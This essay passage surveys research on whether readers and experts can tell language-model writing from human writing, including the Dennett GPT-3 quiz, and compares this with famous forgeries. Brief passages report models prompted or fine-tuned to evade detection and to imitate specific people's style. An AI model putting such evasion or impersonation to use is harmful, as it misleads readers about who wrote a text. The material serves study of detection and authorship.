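Readers did worse than chance at telling AI-generated poems from human ones in Porter and Machery (2024), *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. The 1,634 participants, who were not experts in poetry, each read ten poems. According to Smithsonian Magazine, five were by a famous poet such as Emily Dickinson or T.S. Eliot, and ChatGPT-3.5 had written the other five in that poet's style. Participants were right 46.6 percent of the time, and they judged the AI poems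 to be human-written more often than they did the poets' own.

According to a press release from Nature Asia, Porter and Machery's explanation is that readers found the machine's poems more direct and easier to understand, expected to like human poems better, and so concluded that the poems they liked were human. A second experiment, with 696 participants, supports their claim about expectations. People who believed a machine had written a poem rated it lower on 13 of 14 qualities than people who believed a human had, regardless of who actually wrote it. People who knew nothing about the source rated the machine's poems higher than the human ones.

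Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, disputed the poems' merit. His objection is compatible with the participants' errors, since a banal poem is easy to follow. The participants took their enjoyment of a poem as evidence that a person wrote it, which works only if people write the more enjoyable poems.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on news articles by people and by six language models, and found no reliable difference between the scores that readers gave to human and machine texts. This is weak evidence that readers cannot tell them apart, because machines had written about 98 percent of the articles. If the judgments divided in the same proportion, fewer than fifty concerned human writing, and so small a sample could easily hide a real difference. The models were also old, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.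 Readers in the study who called themselves familiar with fake news were more accurate, and accuracy fell after about thirty articles, as readers tired and increasingly answered "fake".

Knowing a subject and the kind of document well does little to help readers tell machine-written text from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 percent of machine-written academic passages in German and 64 percent of human ones. In another, 45 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell a machine's answers to newspaper readers' mental-health questions from those of experts. Eight spine surgeons did no better with personal statements from applicants for training posts. The groups are small, and an old model writing in an unfamiliar genre may be a different test from a current model writing as a close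 colleague.

With moral arguments, readers do somewhat better, and they go partly by the reasoning. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed people justifications for moral and everyday choices and asked who or what had written each one. Accuracy was always above chance but below 75 percent. Readers were influenced by length, typos and first-person pronouns, and also by words such as "lives" and "save", which signal cost-benefit reasoning. That last cue had some basis in what the models valued. The 2024 preprint, *The Moral Turing Test*, reported that the models were much more likely than people to justify an act by its results in dilemmas such as the trolley problem, where one person's death would save several others.

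Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with a justification when they thought a machine had written it, whether or not one had. Advice in a simulated researcher's convincing voice could therefore win more agreement than the same advice in prose that sounds machine-written, even from readers who intend to judge only the advice.

Writers can exploit what readers look for. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports 1,999 comparisons, each between a document by a writer who had seen a warning about AI detection and one by a writer who had not. Judges took the warned writer's document for the human one 54 percent of the time. The warning alone produced this small effect, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

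### Readers who know how machines write

People who often use chatbots for writing are far better at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from American publications and half written by language models from the same headlines. Four readers who seldom or never used chatbots for writing caught 57 percent of the machine-written articles but also flagged about 52 percent of the human ones as machine-written, which is close to guessing. Their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Five readers who used chatbots heavily for writing and editing caught 93 percent and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the human articles. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

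The heavy users had no special training and received no feedback. Of their explanations, 53 percent mentioned vocabulary, 36 percent sentence structure, 25 percent grammar and punctuation, 24 percent originality and 22 percent the way people quoted in the article spoke. They knew which words models overuse, while the other readers took any fancy word, neutral tone or grammatical slip as a sign of a model, though people make more slips than models do. The explanations rarely mentioned factual accuracy.

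Russell and colleagues then paid the five to list their clues, gave the list to a model, o1-pro, and told it to avoid them. The majority vote was still right on all sixty articles in that round, but one of the five missed every machine-written article. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro had used both. A single expert who relies on one favourite cue can fail completely, even if a panel with varied cues does well.

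These readers were experts on machine writing. They didn't know the journalists or, in most cases, the subject, and they looked for signs that a machine had written the text. A reader of a simulated Sauer has to judge whether the reply is hers, and a text without machine habits may still be nothing like her. Fine-tuning can also remove many of those habits, as the detection program's drop from 97 to 3 percent suggests.

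The same kind of expertise works on scientific prose. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader judged 120 introductions to research articles, half of them by Claude, and was right about 108. For thirty of Claude's introductions, the instructions described the pattern that linguists find in introductions written by people, who typically establish a topic, point out a gap and announce how the paper will fill it. The reader identified all thirty as Claude's, but only 24 of the thirty written without this guidance. If anything, the guidance made Claude's writing easier to identify, perhaps because Claude followed the pattern too closely, though with only one reader that remains a guess.

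Current models can judge separately whether a person or a machine produced a text's prose and its ideas, two questions that human readers mix up. Desai and colleagues, whose work on unmasking anonymous reviewers appeared in the previous section, also tested models on this. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the prose 94 percent of the time and about the ideas 97 percent of the time. Some of the documents were stories that people had written in their own words from a model's plot, and Claude traced the ideas to a machine in 98 percent of these.

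Desai and colleagues found that when Fable 5.2 identified who wrote anonymous reviews, it was right more often when its explanation cited technical reasoning or earlier work, and wrong more often when it cited layout and form. A reviewer's technical reasoning depends on what the reviewer thinks matters. Rebora's readers knew only one short story by each candidate, so they had no chance to learn what Rose thinks matters. A colleague of Sauer's might know what she thinks matters, but most people who read a simulation of her will not.

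### Is it unreasonable to rely on style?

Style is good evidence of who wrote a text, but most readers use it badly. Readers also use style to decide how seriously to take an argument, and the case for doing so is stronger than the experiments suggest.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who worked on the experiment with Daniel Dennett's answers, argued in July 2026 that readers have reason to care whether a person wrote a philosophical text. The philosophy news site Daily Nous published long extracts from his post in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. The post explains why he does not want emails about philosophy written by a language model, and why he thinks journals should reject such submissions. He accepts that a reader could in principle judge any argument on its merits, whoever wrote it, but in practice readers have limited time and often read outside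 their own speciality, so they need evidence about how good the evidence is. Expert authorship is one such piece of evidence. He argues that experts choose words under the influence of knowledge they may not know they are using, which makes their wording more sensitive to the subject than a model's would be. Human authorship therefore counts for something even if a model produced an identical text.

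Schwitzgebel adds that an expert can't get the same result by approving a machine's draft. Writing makes people search for the right word, but when they read a draft they tend to accept an approximate one. Suppose Sauer asks a model to draft her comments on the student's result, and the draft calls the improvement "remarkably consistent" across languages. She would have written "suspiciously even", but on a busy day she might approve the draft, and the student would not get the warning.

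The readers who replied to the post disagreed about how far this goes. Dale Miller argued that acceptance by a good journal is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that knowing a human wrote it hardly adds to it. Another commenter answered that published papers vary a great deal, and that authors have usually thought about their topic much longer than any referee. Eli Alshanetsky accepted the value of an expert's wording but pointed out that nobody can verify who chose the words, so a rule requiring human authorship would rest on honesty pledges and editors' hunches. The detection experiments support him. One commenter said he used to assume that a difficult passage would make sense if he worked at it, but no longer does when a model wrote the text.

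The weakest premise is Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts think better than language models, which one commenter challenged directly. For simulated researchers, it is enough that the model thinks differently. Sauer's wording can then be evidence of *her* thinking even if the model thinks better.

The argument counts against using the voice-matching test on a simulation. Schwitzgebel begins with a reader who knows that an expert wrote the text and infers that there is thought behind the words. Someone who judges a simulation by its voice must first infer the author from the wording, then the thinking from the author. Schwitzgebel makes only the second inference. People who consult a simulated Sauer already know that the first one fails, because she did not write the reply. The trust that readers rightly give her own emails therefore doesn't carry over to a text that merely sounds like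 them.

Until recently, the first step seldom failed, because a human imitator had to study Sauer's papers and absorbed some of her reasoning by doing so. An imitator with 81 dollars and a file of her writing does not need to understand any of it. For well-known people, even the file may be unnecessary. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum and had it write two comments in that person's style. For 45 percent of the 166 accounts that it was familiar with and could already recognise, it later identified the target from at least one of its own imitations. Human readers might be harder to convince, but the imitations took almost no effort.

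The inference from style still holds when readers have other evidence of the source. A colleague who watches Sauer answer an unexpected question at a whiteboard can reasonably learn from her choice of words, because no one else is choosing them. An editor who knows that an unsigned report came from Sauer or Brandt, and that neither uses a model to write reports, can go by style to decide which of them wrote it. The same words are much weaker evidence in a message from a stranger or from a system built to sound like Sauer.

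Even then, some word choices are informative for the same reason a well-placed hedge is. If a simulation called the student's result "suspiciously even" and called a result that really was sound "consistent", it would have noticed what Sauer notices. But a reader can only recognize this by checking the results.

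## Could experts tell Daniel Dennett's answers from a language model's?

Most readers in the experiments so far knew little about the author whose work they were judging. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports a 2022 test of people who knew a great deal. Specialists on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to pick out his answers to ten questions from answers by a language model, and they were right 51 percent of the time. The model was GPT-3, released in 2020, so the score is dated. The individual questions are still useful, because on some of them the specialists' choices show whether they went by Dennett's wording or by his opinions.

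### The model and the quiz

Eric Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, working first with Matthew Crosby and later with Schwitzgebel's son David, fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. Dennett, who wrote about consciousness, free will, evolution and religion, agreed to the experiment.

Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) describe the pilot work in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*. They removed headers, footnotes and references from Dennett's text by hand, since a stray footnote in an answer would reveal that a model had written it. They then cut the text into pieces of up to about 750 words and trained the model to produce each piece from an empty prompt. The model therefore learned to write more text like Dennett's, but its training never paired a question with his answer.

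Dennett wrote a paragraph in reply to each of the ten questions, on subjects such as God, free will, the self, animal pain and the work of his fellow philosopher David Chalmers. The researchers gave the model the same questions in the form of an interview transcript that broke off after Dennett's name. Schwitzgebel (2022) sets out the rules for choosing its answers in *Results*:

- They cut each answer at the first full stop after it came within five words of the length of Dennett's.
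- They threw out answers that were too short or contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", about a third of the total.
- They kept the first four that remained for each question, good or bad.
- They made all quotation marks and dashes uniform, so that typography could not identify the author.

Three groups took the quiz. Dennett or Strasser had nominated the 25 experts for their knowledge of Dennett's work. Another 302 people followed a link from Schwitzgebel's blog, and 57 percent of them reported a graduate degree in philosophy. The third group was 98 college graduates from a website that recruits research participants. People in this group answered five questions each, knew only that one answer came from a well-known philosopher, and earned an extra dollar for getting three right.

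### The scores

Strasser and her colleagues had predicted in advance that professional philosophers would be right more than 80 percent of the time.

| | Average score | Correct | Equivalent with only two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.08 of 10 | 51% | 81% |
| Blog readers | 4.8 of 10 | 48% | 79% |
| Ordinary participants | 1.2 of 5 | 24% | 56% |
| Prediction for experts | 8 of 10 | 80% | 94% |
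| Guessing | 2 of 10 | 20% | 50% |

The last column estimates how often readers would choose Dennett's answer over a single machine answer, so that the scores can be compared with experiments in which readers chose between two texts. It uses a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. If a reader is *w* times as likely to choose Dennett's answer as any one of the machine's, the chance of choosing it from five answers is *w* / (*w* + 4). A score of 51 percent gives *w* ≈ 4.2, and with a single machine answer the chance would be *w* / (*w* + 1), or 81 percent. The rule assumes that the four machine answers were equally tempting, which they were not, so the column is only a rough guide.

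Getting half the questions right is well above chance when each has five possible answers. Someone guessing at random would get five or more of the ten right only about 3 percent of the time. But no expert got all ten, one got nine, and most scored between three and eight. The experts also beat the blog readers by less than a third of a question on average, so their extra years with Dennett's work helped them very little.

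After each guess, experts and blog readers rated all five answers from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like what Dennett might say"). In the preliminary figures, the experts gave Dennett's real answers an average of 3.5 and the machine's 2.3. This is evidence that they could tell the two apart, though the ratings partly repeat the guesses, since people tend to give the highest rating to the answer they have just picked. A simulation would have needed an average of only 3.5, not 5, to match Dennett's own answers.

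### Chalmers and Fodor

The experts did best on two questions, with 80 and 76 percent correct, and in both the editing had left in a clue. Dennett called Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, another philosopher he knew, by their first names. The model had learned from books and articles, where authors mostly use surnames. One blog reader noticed the pattern towards the end of the quiz and said it helped.

Without these two questions, the experts' average falls to 44 percent:

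(5.08 − 0.80 − 0.76) / 8 = 0.44

Experts would have got some of the answers to the two questions right without the first names, because some will have recognised what Dennett thought of his colleagues and guessing alone would have produced 20 percent. If the names explained everything above guessing, the experts would have scored about 39 percent on the full quiz without them, because (3.52 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 10 ≈ 0.39. They would probably have scored between 39 and 51 percent without this clue.

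Dennett's use of first names reflects his friendships and has no bearing on whether he would accept an argument. A developer could copy the habit by adding one line to the prompt.

### Robots with beliefs

The hardest question asked whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs, and whether a chess-playing machine has beliefs only as a convenient fiction. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Only five of the 25 experts chose this answer, the number expected from guessing.

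Eleven experts chose a machine answer that said some robots already have beliefs and desires and cited Rodney Brooks's work at MIT. Eight chose a machine answer that called a chess computer's internal representations a fiction. That answer was longer than the rules allowed because the researchers had miscounted, and the extra length may have helped it.

The experts had a good reason for their choice. Dennett was famous for the intentional stance, the view that a thing has beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. He applied this view to chess computers, and he liked to mention Brooks's robots. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), Schwitzgebel says the model's answer was arguably truer to Dennett's published work than Dennett's own. Dennett had become much more sceptical about AI by the end of his career, but his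 later doubts were a small part of the text the model was trained on.

Dennett also told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he still thought chess computers were agents of a very limited kind. The language model's answer may therefore have been closer to his considered view than it seems from his own short reply.

The wording of the answers would have been a better guide on this question than the opinions in them. Schwitzgebel thought the quip about the baby had a wit that the model's answers lacked, and one blog reader called it "delightfully clever" and chose correctly because of it. The experts who chose wrong seem to have weighed what the answer said. This is evidence against the simple explanation that a familiar voice fooled the experts. In retrospect, Schwitzgebel thinks the model captured Dennett's content better than his style.

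A simulation of any researcher with a long career has the same problem. A model trained on everything Sauer has written may defend a view she held for twenty years and gave up last spring. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested giving recent texts more weight in training. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible, but warned that relying too heavily on a few texts can make a model's output strange or unstable. His student Bhavya Sharma, who built a simulation of him, describes a trade-off between fidelity to existing texts and novelty. A perfectly faithful simulation could only quote those texts, while a very inventive one would no longer resemble any particular person.

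### Free will

On free will, too, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's. Dennett replied that the questioner already showed free will by asking for reasons and weighing whether they were persuasive, and that anyone who lost that freedom would have to be institutionalised. Eleven of the 25 experts chose an answer in which the model called the question huge and complex, then distinguished kinds of freedom, such as not being physically constrained.

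Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, meaning he thought free will could exist even if earlier causes determine everything people do. The machine's answer was a standard opening for compatibilists, so it fitted his position and that of almost any other compatibilist. Like the Helsinki reply in Sauer's voice, it was a reasonable answer that the field might give on average. The experts' only reason to reject it was that Dennett would have said something more pointed.

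Some blog readers took Dennett's joke as a sign that a machine had written the answer. One, who knew GPT-3's habits better than Dennett's, thought the model had drifted off the subject in the remark about institutions. Another complained that both of Dennett's answers looked as if a computer had thrown them together.

Even if the two questions with first names inflated the experts' score, the questions on robots and free will may have understated their ability. Dennett's answer got five votes on robots and between five and ten on free will. Leaving out the robot and free will questions would raise the experts' average to between 56 and 59 percent.

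### Answers that Dennett would have rejected

A specialist could easily catch some of the model's mistakes. One answer on free will described Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves*, published in 2003, as coming out next year with a chapter on "the illusion of free will", although Dennett argued that free will is real. Another included the claim that most people want no freedom worth having, because they have almost no appetite for risk.

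The pilot work contains a clearer failure of judgment. Strasser and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Two answers leaned towards yes and two were no. Dennett regarded the term "phenomenal consciousness" as misleading, even when people applied it to themselves. A good answer could have objected to the term while accepting that machines might be conscious, but none of the four did this. One called him "a materialist, but not a physicalist", though most philosophers treat the two labels as nearly the same.

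A model that changes its answer from one attempt to the next can still do well in a quiz like this one, because it gets four attempts at each question and only one has to look right. On the robot question, 19 of the 20 votes for machine answers went to two of the four. Someone consulting a simulated Sauer usually reads a single answer, which might be one of the bad ones.

According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Dennett thought most of the machine's answers were "pretty good", a few were nonsense or badly misunderstood his views, and a few of the best were ones he would sign without further ado. The quiz counted an expert as wrong for choosing any machine answer, even one he would have signed, so it measured whether experts could tell what he had written rather than what he believed.

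### Did the model copy him?

When the researchers presented the results, some listeners suggested that the model was repeating Dennett's sentences, which would explain why experts mistook its answers for his. Schwitzgebel (2022) answered them in *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words*. A plagiarism checker found 5 percent overall similarity between the machine's answers and existing texts, and marked none of the passages as similar to the training material. A direct search found five matching strings of seven or more words and sixteen of six words. They were book titles and stock phrases such as "there is no such thing as a".

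One reader asked how much Dennett's own ten answers repeated his earlier work, which would have been a useful comparison. Gupta and Ishihara made that comparison for their product reviewers and found that Gemini 3 Pro copied far more than people naturally repeat themselves. The Dennett model seems to have relied less on copying to win its votes than Gemini did.

### How much judgment showed through?

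The experts beat chance by a wide margin and rated Dennett's answers well above the model's, so the answers differed in thinking, or at least in manner. The experts had only a paragraph per answer and could not ask follow-up questions. Schwitzgebel insisted that the quiz was not a Turing test, in which a judge holds a conversation, and had no doubt that experts who could talk to the model at length would soon have recognized it as a machine.

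Newer models would be harder to identify as machines. *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (Bradley, 2026) reports that judges in live conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The model had detailed instructions about what kind of person to play, and without them the figure fell to 36 percent, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. But the model only had to pass as a human, not as a specific person. A simulated Dennett would face a harder task if a specialist asked why Dennett had changed his mind about robots.

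The quiz also had no questions that required a decision about a new result, such as whether to spend three months on a student's surprising finding. Such decisions are the part of judgment that matters most to people who want to simulate researchers. Dennett had published for decades on free will, belief and consciousness, so the model could do well by reproducing opinions already in its training material.

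### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the quiz with a newer model. Dennett died in April 2024, so nobody can ask him new questions, and his ten answers may be in a current model's training data. Several later studies examine parts of the same problem.

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* as the guests who had answered them on air. A representative sample of 948 British people rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. The difference was clear when participants saw one answer at a time and small when they saw both. About half of the real answers differed in content from the imitations, yet how similar the content was had almost no relation to how authentic an answer seemed (a correlation of −0.16). Participants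 rated a real answer lower when the researchers attributed it to someone else, so they did pay some attention to the speaker.

These judges were members of the public, and the guests had been speaking without preparation on television, but the comparison still shows how unreliable a single cue can be. The real guests used phrases like "I think" far more often than the imitations did, and the judges did not notice. In the Dennett quiz, the machine overused "I think", and a blog reader scored eight out of ten partly by ruling out every answer that contained it.

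The closest recent equivalent to the simulated Dennett is a pair of bots built from the publications of two heritage scholars. Deng and Liu (2026), in *The Relic Condition*, extracted each scholar's habits of reasoning from the texts, turned them into instructions for a language model, and had the bots review papers, supervise students, give lectures and debate. Three senior academics judged the work good enough in every report on reviewing and supervision, and in every overall assessment they placed the bots at or above the level of an Australian senior lecturer.

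Deng and Liu argue that the bots captured how each scholar reasons. The assessors described one bot as better at policing concepts and the other as better at turning ideas into research designs, as the scholars' own work would suggest, and each bot kept its commitments when the speaking order changed. This is better evidence than a familiar voice because it concerns what the bots emphasised. But the assessors were rating quality, so to learn whether a bot reaches the same judgments as its scholar, the researchers would have to give both the same paper and compare their verdicts.

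Machine-written philosophy has also become much better. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymous philosophical texts. An earlier version of the study, *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), reports that by 2025 the machine's texts scored above the average for philosophy PhDs and professors on several measures. Over the same period, the scholars grew more insistent that the machine was not doing real philosophy. In 2022 an expert could reject many of GPT-3's answers because they were vague or missed the question. A current model would give far fewer such answers, so the expert would have to know what Dennett in particular would have said.

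## Why did forged paintings, poems and music fool connoisseurs?

The Dennett specialists had only one paragraph of text per answer to judge from. A connoisseur, someone who attributes works through long acquaintance with an artist, usually has the object itself, more time and a reputation to lose. Connoisseurs have still accepted forgeries, including poor ones. In the best-documented cases, the forger worked from the same idea of the artist's style that the expert used to judge the work.

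### The Vermeer that scholars expected

The Dutch painter Johannes Vermeer (1632–1675) left about 35 paintings, most of them quiet interiors. A few early works look different, including his only surviving biblical scene, *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary*. In the 1930s scholars wondered how he had got from the early works to the interiors, and some suspected that he had gone to Italy and studied Caravaggio's work.

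Han van Meegeren, a Dutch portraitist, forged a missing link between Caravaggio and Vermeer. He took a seventeenth-century canvas and removed most of the picture with pumice and water, but kept the network of cracks. He then painted *The Supper at Emmaus* on it, basing the composition on Caravaggio and taking the blue and yellow, the bread and the white jug from Vermeer's mature work. Oil paint normally takes about fifty years to harden, so he mixed his pigments with a synthetic resin and baked the canvas.

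In September 1937 a lawyer who believed the picture was genuine showed it to Abraham Bredius, a Dutch art historian in his eighties whose colleagues called him "the Pope". Bredius announced the discovery in the *Burlington Magazine*, calling the picture "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer". The website Essential Vermeer reprints much of the article on its page *van meegeren*. It would be hard for any painting to fail this test, because Bredius took resemblances to Vermeer's other work as proof of authorship and differences from it as proof of greatness. The Museum Boymans in Rotterdam bought the picture for 520,000 guilders.

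Van Meegeren had targeted Bredius before. Around 1932 he painted a *Lady and Gentleman at the Spinet* with several elements from Vermeer's *Allegory of Faith*, a painting Bredius had discovered, and Bredius certified the forgery as genuine. According to a review reposted on the blog The Forger Strikes Back, Edward Dolnick, who wrote a book on the case, says a forger must include the touches that will make the expert say "Just as I figured".

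The theory that Vermeer had studied in Italy made *Emmaus* credible, and the painting then became evidence for the theory. In 1938 TIME's *art from a linen closet* reported it as strong evidence. The magazine also noted that the wine jug and some of the models reappeared in well-known later paintings, and van Meegeren had taken them from those paintings.

Bredius could have made a better comparison, with the *Allegory of Faith*, a mature religious painting by Vermeer. It is baroque, unlike *Emmaus* with its still, gaunt figures. Bredius had owned the *Allegory*, and Dirk Hannema, the director who bought *Emmaus*, had displayed it in his museum. The *Allegory* left the Netherlands in 1928. A reviewer of two books on the affair in The New York Review of Books finds it amazing that within ten years both men had forgotten what Vermeer's religious art looked like.

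Part of the painting's appeal came from the tastes of the decade when it was made. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, points out that the deep-set, hollow eyes resemble those in photographs of 1930s celebrities. Critics thought more highly of the picture because they admired that look, but they saw it so often that they did not notice it was modern. The art historian Jonathan Lopez, quoted in *Finding the present in the past*, thinks every successful forgery contains some of the taste of its time. A simulated Sauer could seem more convincing for the same reason if it attributed to her the opinions her readers currently admire.

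### Fakes in the reference set

Between 1941 and 1943 van Meegeren's agents sold five more biblical "Vermeers". The first was a *Head of Christ*, which two museum directors took for a study for *Emmaus*. The attribution of the whole series depended on *Emmaus*. Vermeer's real output included only one biblical scene, so by 1943 van Meegeren had painted six of the seven biblical works under Vermeer's name. Experts who compared a new picture with Vermeer's biblical paintings were therefore comparing it mostly with van Meegeren's forgeries.

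Dolnick, quoted in Essential Vermeer's list of false Vermeers, *erroneously attributed vermeers two*, writes that with *Emmaus* as the benchmark, van Meegeren only had to match his own earlier work. Each new fake widened the definition of a Vermeer. His work got worse, but his prices rose. When asked later why he had not tried harder on *The Blessing of Jacob*, he answered that "they sold just the same".

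According to Irvin, van Meegeren's forgeries also distorted how scholars saw paintings he hadn't made, because while they believed in the fakes, they took some of his habits for Vermeer's. He also forged Frans Hals and Pieter de Hooch, so all three painters would have seemed to share traits that came from him. After a fake is exposed, historians still have to find and correct each conclusion they drew from it. In 1939 the art historian Arie Bob de Vries listed 43 Vermeers in his book on the painter. The 1948 edition listed 35, because the scandal had made him remove every doubtful work. Most of the eight he dropped cannot have been van Meegeren's biblical fakes, since only *Emmaus* was known in 1939.

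A simulated researcher's output could contaminate an archive in the same way. Suppose Sauer has written forty memos on suspiciously even results and objected in 36 of them. Her group then files forty memos by a simulation that objects in only eight. The archive now has objections in 44 of eighty memos, or 55 percent. A new version of the simulation that objects half the time is forty percentage points away from Sauer, but only five away from the archive. Anyone who tests it against the archive will conclude that it judges almost exactly as she does.

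### Goodman on learning to see the difference

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used van Meegeren in *Languages of Art* (1968) to explain why people now find these forgeries so easy to spot. He starts with a harder case, in which a viewer cannot tell an original from a copy. Goodman argues that knowing which is the copy still matters, because it is a reason to think there may be a difference the viewer could learn to see. It also means the viewer should look at both pictures now as training for telling them apart.

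Van Meegeren did not copy existing paintings, so viewers had no original to compare with *Emmaus*. They had to judge it against the works scholars already accepted as Vermeers, which Goodman calls the precedent class. As long as that class included van Meegerens, its members shared few features that a new van Meegeren lacked. After chemists and historians sorted the paintings into two groups, even a layperson could see what each group had in common. On this account, people needed correct labels before they could learn to see the difference.

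Alfred Lessing argued in 1965 that a forgery is aesthetically no worse for being one. Its only fault, he said, is a lack of originality, since a twentieth-century painter who invents a Vermeer adds nothing new to the history of art. Goodman could accept much of this, because he claimed that knowing about forgeries changes what people can learn to see, not that forgeries are worse. Irvin adds that this makes a known forgery useful, much like a control group in an experiment.

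A stronger objection is that people may find *Emmaus* clumsy partly because they know van Meegeren painted it. Still, critics have since listed specific visible faults, such as limp hands and light from no identifiable source, that anyone can check against a genuine Vermeer.

Goodman's argument also limits what we can conclude when judges fail to tell a simulation from the original. If they have never seen labelled examples of each, they may not have learned the difference yet.

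### The Hitler diaries

In April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had about sixty volumes of Adolf Hitler's diaries, which it had bought for 9.3 million marks. Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had forged them in the previous two years.

*Stern* had asked handwriting examiners to compare a sample of the new material with Hitler's known writing. Some of the supposedly known writing came from the private collection of Gerd Heidemann, the reporter who had obtained the diaries, and Kujau had forged that as well. One examiner, the American Ordway Hilton, could not read German but was sure that the same person had written both sets. He was right about the comparison samples Kujau had forged, because Kujau had also written the new material.

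Hilton's method was sound, and a more careful examiner would have got the same answer from the same samples. Kujau's forgeries had also fooled the historians Eberhard Jäckel and Axel Kuhn, whose 1980 scholarly edition of Hitler's early writings included dozens of them, some of them poems.

The British historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, who had investigated Hitler's death for British intelligence, examined the volumes in a Swiss bank for the owners of *The Sunday Times* and pronounced them genuine. The quantity impressed him, because he thought it unlikely that anyone would forge so much. At *Stern*'s press conference he announced that he had changed his mind. Quantity was reasonable evidence of authenticity when a forger had to write sixty volumes by hand, but it is worthless as evidence when a language model can produce that many in Sauer's voice overnight.

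The contents of the forged Hitler diaries matched the historical record because Konrad Kujau had copied much of them from Max Domarus's published collection of Hitler's speeches, including some of Domarus's mistakes. A historian who checked the diaries against the standard reference works was therefore comparing two copies of the same record.

### Haydn's lost sonatas

An old catalogue of Joseph Haydn's music gives the opening bars of several early piano sonatas that are otherwise lost. In 1993 Winfried Michel, a recorder teacher in Münster, wrote six complete sonatas that began with those bars. He had already published many pieces in an early eighteenth-century style under the name Giovanni Paolo Simonetti.

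The pianist Paul Badura-Skoda and his wife Eva, a musicologist, received photocopies of what looked like an old manuscript, and both believed the music was Haydn's. H. C. Robbins Landon, who had written a five-volume study of Haydn, believed it too and announced the find that December.

Landon was well qualified to catch a false Haydn, because he had caught one before. For almost two centuries publishers and players had credited Haydn with six string quartets known as Opus 3, and Haydn himself had let them into the catalogue of his works in 1805. Musicologists felt that the quartets did not fit his development, and evidence about the first publisher gave their suspicion a basis. In 1964 Landon and Alan Tyson proposed that this publisher had replaced the name of a minor composer, Romanus Hoffstetter, with Haydn's to increase sales.

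The first bars of each of Michel's sonatas really were Haydn's, so the easy check supported the forgery. The rest had to sound like early Haydn, and Michel and the scholars both had a fairly firm idea of how that sounded. He had also chosen works that everyone knew were missing, as van Meegeren had with the Italian Vermeer. Specialists who studied the photocopies soon objected to the handwriting and notation, and nobody produced the original manuscript. The sonatas appeared in print in 1995 as Haydn's, "supplemented and edited" by Michel.

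### Ern Malley

The Australian poets James McAuley and Harold Stewart invented a poet instead of imitating a real one. In 1943 they wrote the complete works of Ern Malley, a mechanic and insurance salesman who had supposedly died at 25, and sent them to Max Harris, the young editor of the modernist magazine *Angry Penguins*. They wrote the covering letter as Malley's sister Ethel, who said she did not understand poetry and wondered if the poems were any good. Harris printed all of them in 1944 as the work of a major poet.

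A Sydney newspaper exposed the hoax within weeks. The two men said they had written the poems in an afternoon by taking phrases from books opened at random, including an American report on draining the swamps where mosquitoes breed. They wanted to find out whether admirers of this kind of poetry could tell it from nonsense.

Harris replied that the hoaxers had written better than they meant to. The English critic Herbert Read agreed, cabling that he would have been deceived too and that the parody had touched unconscious sources of inspiration in its makers. Both men had a stake in the kind of poetry the hoaxers despised, but later readers without that stake have also admired the poems. A 1991 Penguin anthology of modern Australian poetry printed all of them. The hoaxers' account was also slightly incomplete, because the first poem, about Dürer's picture of Innsbruck, was a serious piece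 that McAuley had written earlier.

On the other side, a reader can find meaning in almost any striking sequence of images, and the writers say they put none there. The dispute is over whether a poem's quality depends on what its author was trying to do. Even if the poems are good, Harris was wrong about the mind behind them, because he thought a dying man had worked for years to say these things. Similarly, a simulated Sauer could give somebody a useful idea without having Sauer's reasons, and the person would be wrong to expect the next idea to follow from those reasons.

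Later hoaxers sent fluent nonsense to academic journals. Their targets were editors and referees who judged arguments, whereas Harris had judged poems.

### What exposed the forgeries

| Forgery | What experts compared it with | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Supper at Emmaus* | Vermeer's interiors and a theory about his youth | Confession, then resin, cracks and pigments |
| Hitler diaries | Handwriting samples, some by the same forger | Postwar materials in the paper and bindings |
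| Haydn sonatas | Opening bars in an old catalogue, and early Haydn | Handwriting and notation, and a missing original |
| Ern Malley | The manner of a poetic movement | Newspaper inquiries and confession |

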